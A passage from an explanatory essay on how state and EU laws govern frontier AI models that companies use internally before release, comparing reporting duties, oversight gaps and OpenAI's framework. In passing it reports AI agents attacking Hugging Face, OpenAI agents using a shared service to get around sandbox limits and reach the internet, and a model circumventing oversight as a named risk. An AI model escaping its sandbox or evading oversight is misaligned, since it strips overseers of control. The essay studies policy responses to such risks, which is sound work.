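SB 53 also protects employees who report a serious danger, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. An engineer who noticed something alarming while training a model might not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law could still help. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as a large developer.

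### The months before the public report

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report on a new model by the day it deploys the model. A large developer must also include its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The report is useful to customers, who can read it before using the model, but it does not help with a theft or a failure of control that happened three months earlier.

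Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before giving it to cybersecurity partners for their own work on 7 April 2026. That release would count as deployment under California's definition, and no public report was due during the internal use before it. If Anthropic had sent the state a quarterly summary on 23 February, the day before internal use began, the next would have been due in late May, almost seven weeks after the public announcement.

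The law doesn't require a public report on a model that the company never releases. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model of this kind. The state might receive a summary of the risks from using such a model internally, but outside researchers would have no right to see that summary.

### How the other laws differ

New York's law goes further than California's in a few ways. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This duty begins before training, but the statement covers only the company, its main owners and its contacts, not the model. The company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. It needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule.

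*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add to the reporting rules. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report.

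Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires independent yearly audits under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). From 2028, auditors will check whether a large developer has followed its framework and met its reporting duties, including those on internal use. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and can see unredacted documents. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

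In the EU, a company can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how to comply with the AI Act. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including development, and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they have to submit a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model in internal use, regulators mainly see the company's general safety framework.

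| Law | First duty | Report on internal use | Report on a particular model | Report of a serious incident | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Once training starts: a public safety framework | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months | Public, by the day of release | To the same office within 15 days | 1 January 2026, the default date for a California law of 2025 |
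| New York, RAISE Act | Before training: registration. Also a public safety framework | Confidential summary to the new state office every three months | Public, by the day of release | To the same office within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Before training: registration. A public safety framework from 2028 | Confidential summary to the state emergency agency every three months | Public, by the day of release | To the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
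| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | At release, or at internal use on Kwon and Casper's reading. The Code then also covers development | No separate report; regulators see the general safety framework | To regulators, when the model goes on the market | To regulators, at any stage | 2 August 2025 |

Federal rules could still override the state laws. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that President Trump issued an executive order seeking to take control of AI regulation from the states, shortly before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. New York still finalised its law, and Illinois passed a stricter one. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could replace some or all of its requirements.

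### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper examined the laws and proposals of 2025 and found three ways internal models could escape oversight. They wrote in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law.

The first gap is that it is unclear what the law covers. California and New York do not define "extensive" internal use, which could depend on how many people use a model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on its work. In the coup scenario described earlier, only an executive and a few researchers have access to the model. That might be the most dangerous way to use it, but few people would call it extensive. The quarterly summaries are not limited to extensive use, so they could still cover it.

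The second gap is that companies can change an internal model continuously, while the law calls for assessments at particular moments. Staff can train the model further on the company's own code, give it new tools or connect it to other models, all without a formal launch. California and New York let the company decide which changes are large enough to require new disclosures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company reassesses a model only after a single change improves its score by 10%, and each week's changes improve it by 2%. After 13 weeks the score would be about 29% higher, but no change would have triggered a reassessment.

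The EU Code ties reassessment to events such as a material change in capability or access to more tools. This approach is better suited to a model that keeps changing, but the company still judges whether a change is material.

The third gap is that regulators lack information about internal models. They cannot learn about these models from customers or outside researchers, as they can with released ones. They may not know that an internal model exists, and they receive summaries without the underlying test results. New York's register will identify the companies, but not which models they use internally.

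Giving officials stronger powers would not necessarily solve this problem. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which developer to ask. The bill's main penalty applies to deployment, which it defines as letting a model leave the developer's custody, so the penalty would do little about a model that stayed inside the company.

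The Illinois audits should narrow the third gap, since someone outside the company will check whether it did what it claimed. They will help less with the first two, because an auditor can find that a company followed its framework even if the framework defines extensive use too narrowly or leaves out small changes.

### How OpenAI reads its duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, shows how one company has used this discretion. It is both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary of the one that the EU Code requires. Its processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to models that people outside the company can use. They cover internal deployment only "in some cases", which OpenAI does not specify, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

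This is narrower than California's wording. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The law gives circumvention as an example, but OpenAI makes it the only internal risk to which these processes apply. If an employee used an internal model to design a pathogen, the risk would come from internal use even though the model had not circumvented anything. The security section of OpenAI's framework describes screening staff and monitoring for unusual activity, but that is different from assessing what an insider could do with a particular model.

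OpenAI may do more in practice than this document commits it to. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said that its *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. It has since described safety reviews before internal use. However, California can penalise a large developer for breaking the framework that the law requires, but probably not for breaking a voluntary policy.

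The framework also shows how little a public document can reveal about daily operations. OpenAI writes in it that it runs its models in sandboxes, with outgoing connections restricted by default. Two days before publication, some of its agents had already used a shared service to reach the internet. OpenAI may have described the default accurately, but a regulator who read the framework would not have learned that the restriction was failing.

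### A report for each new internal model

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a 2026 guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single form of risk report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU Code. A company would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe. To limit the work, the report could generally focus on the company's most capable or most dangerous internal model.

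The main advantage is that the start of internal use would trigger the report. For Mythos Preview, that would have been 24 February, rather than a quarterly deadline or the announcement in April. The report would also contain more than the law requires, such as the evidence on permissions, monitoring and honeypots described earlier. Most details about insider threats would go to regulators in confidence, while the public could see a summary of the rest.

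The proposal depends on companies choosing to adopt it, and it does not fully solve the problem of gradual change, because somebody still has to decide when a model has become "substantially" more capable. The proposal also starts at internal use, which would be too late to address harm during training. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases during reinforcement learning would cover some of that earlier period, but no state law requires such safety cases.

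### Objections to earlier regulation

Companies have legitimate trade secrets, and a detailed report on an unreleased model could reveal how they built it. Kwon and Casper accept this but point out that other industries have solved similar problems. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. Illinois will let companies require auditors to read documents on the premises and forbid them to take notes. Such arrangements are also expensive for governments, which need secure facilities and staff who can understand the material.

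Reports could also endanger security, because a government office that held details of every company's strongest model and its weaknesses would attract spies. This is one reason to collect only summaries and restrict who can see them, but officials can't check a claim properly without the evidence behind it. Secrecy does not guarantee security either. Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages companies from spending enough to protect their internal models, because strong security is expensive and slows them down.

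Another concern is the burden on research. Scientists constantly change and test models, so requiring a full report for every experiment would slow all research, including safety research. The state laws limit this problem by placing most duties on companies with very large models and revenues. Kwon and Casper suggest starting duties when a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems, whatever the company calls the activity. They argue that this would mostly extend precautions that companies already take for customers. That is only partly convincing, because internal use also needs some separate precautions, which add to the burden.

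The hardest objection to answer is that regulators could not verify compliance. A careful company would spend time on honest reports, while a careless one could send in something reassuring. The rules could instead be based on something measurable, such as the total computing power a company has spent running a model internally. Kwon and Casper note that this would be harder to manipulate than a test of whether use is "extensive", though it might not track the danger closely, because a disastrous cyberattack could need only a little computing power and harmless paperwork might use much more.

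They also suggest larger fines, and barring a company from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies with the rules. The threat of a blocked release would strongly motivate a company that needed customers, but would have little effect on one that planned to keep its best model to itself.
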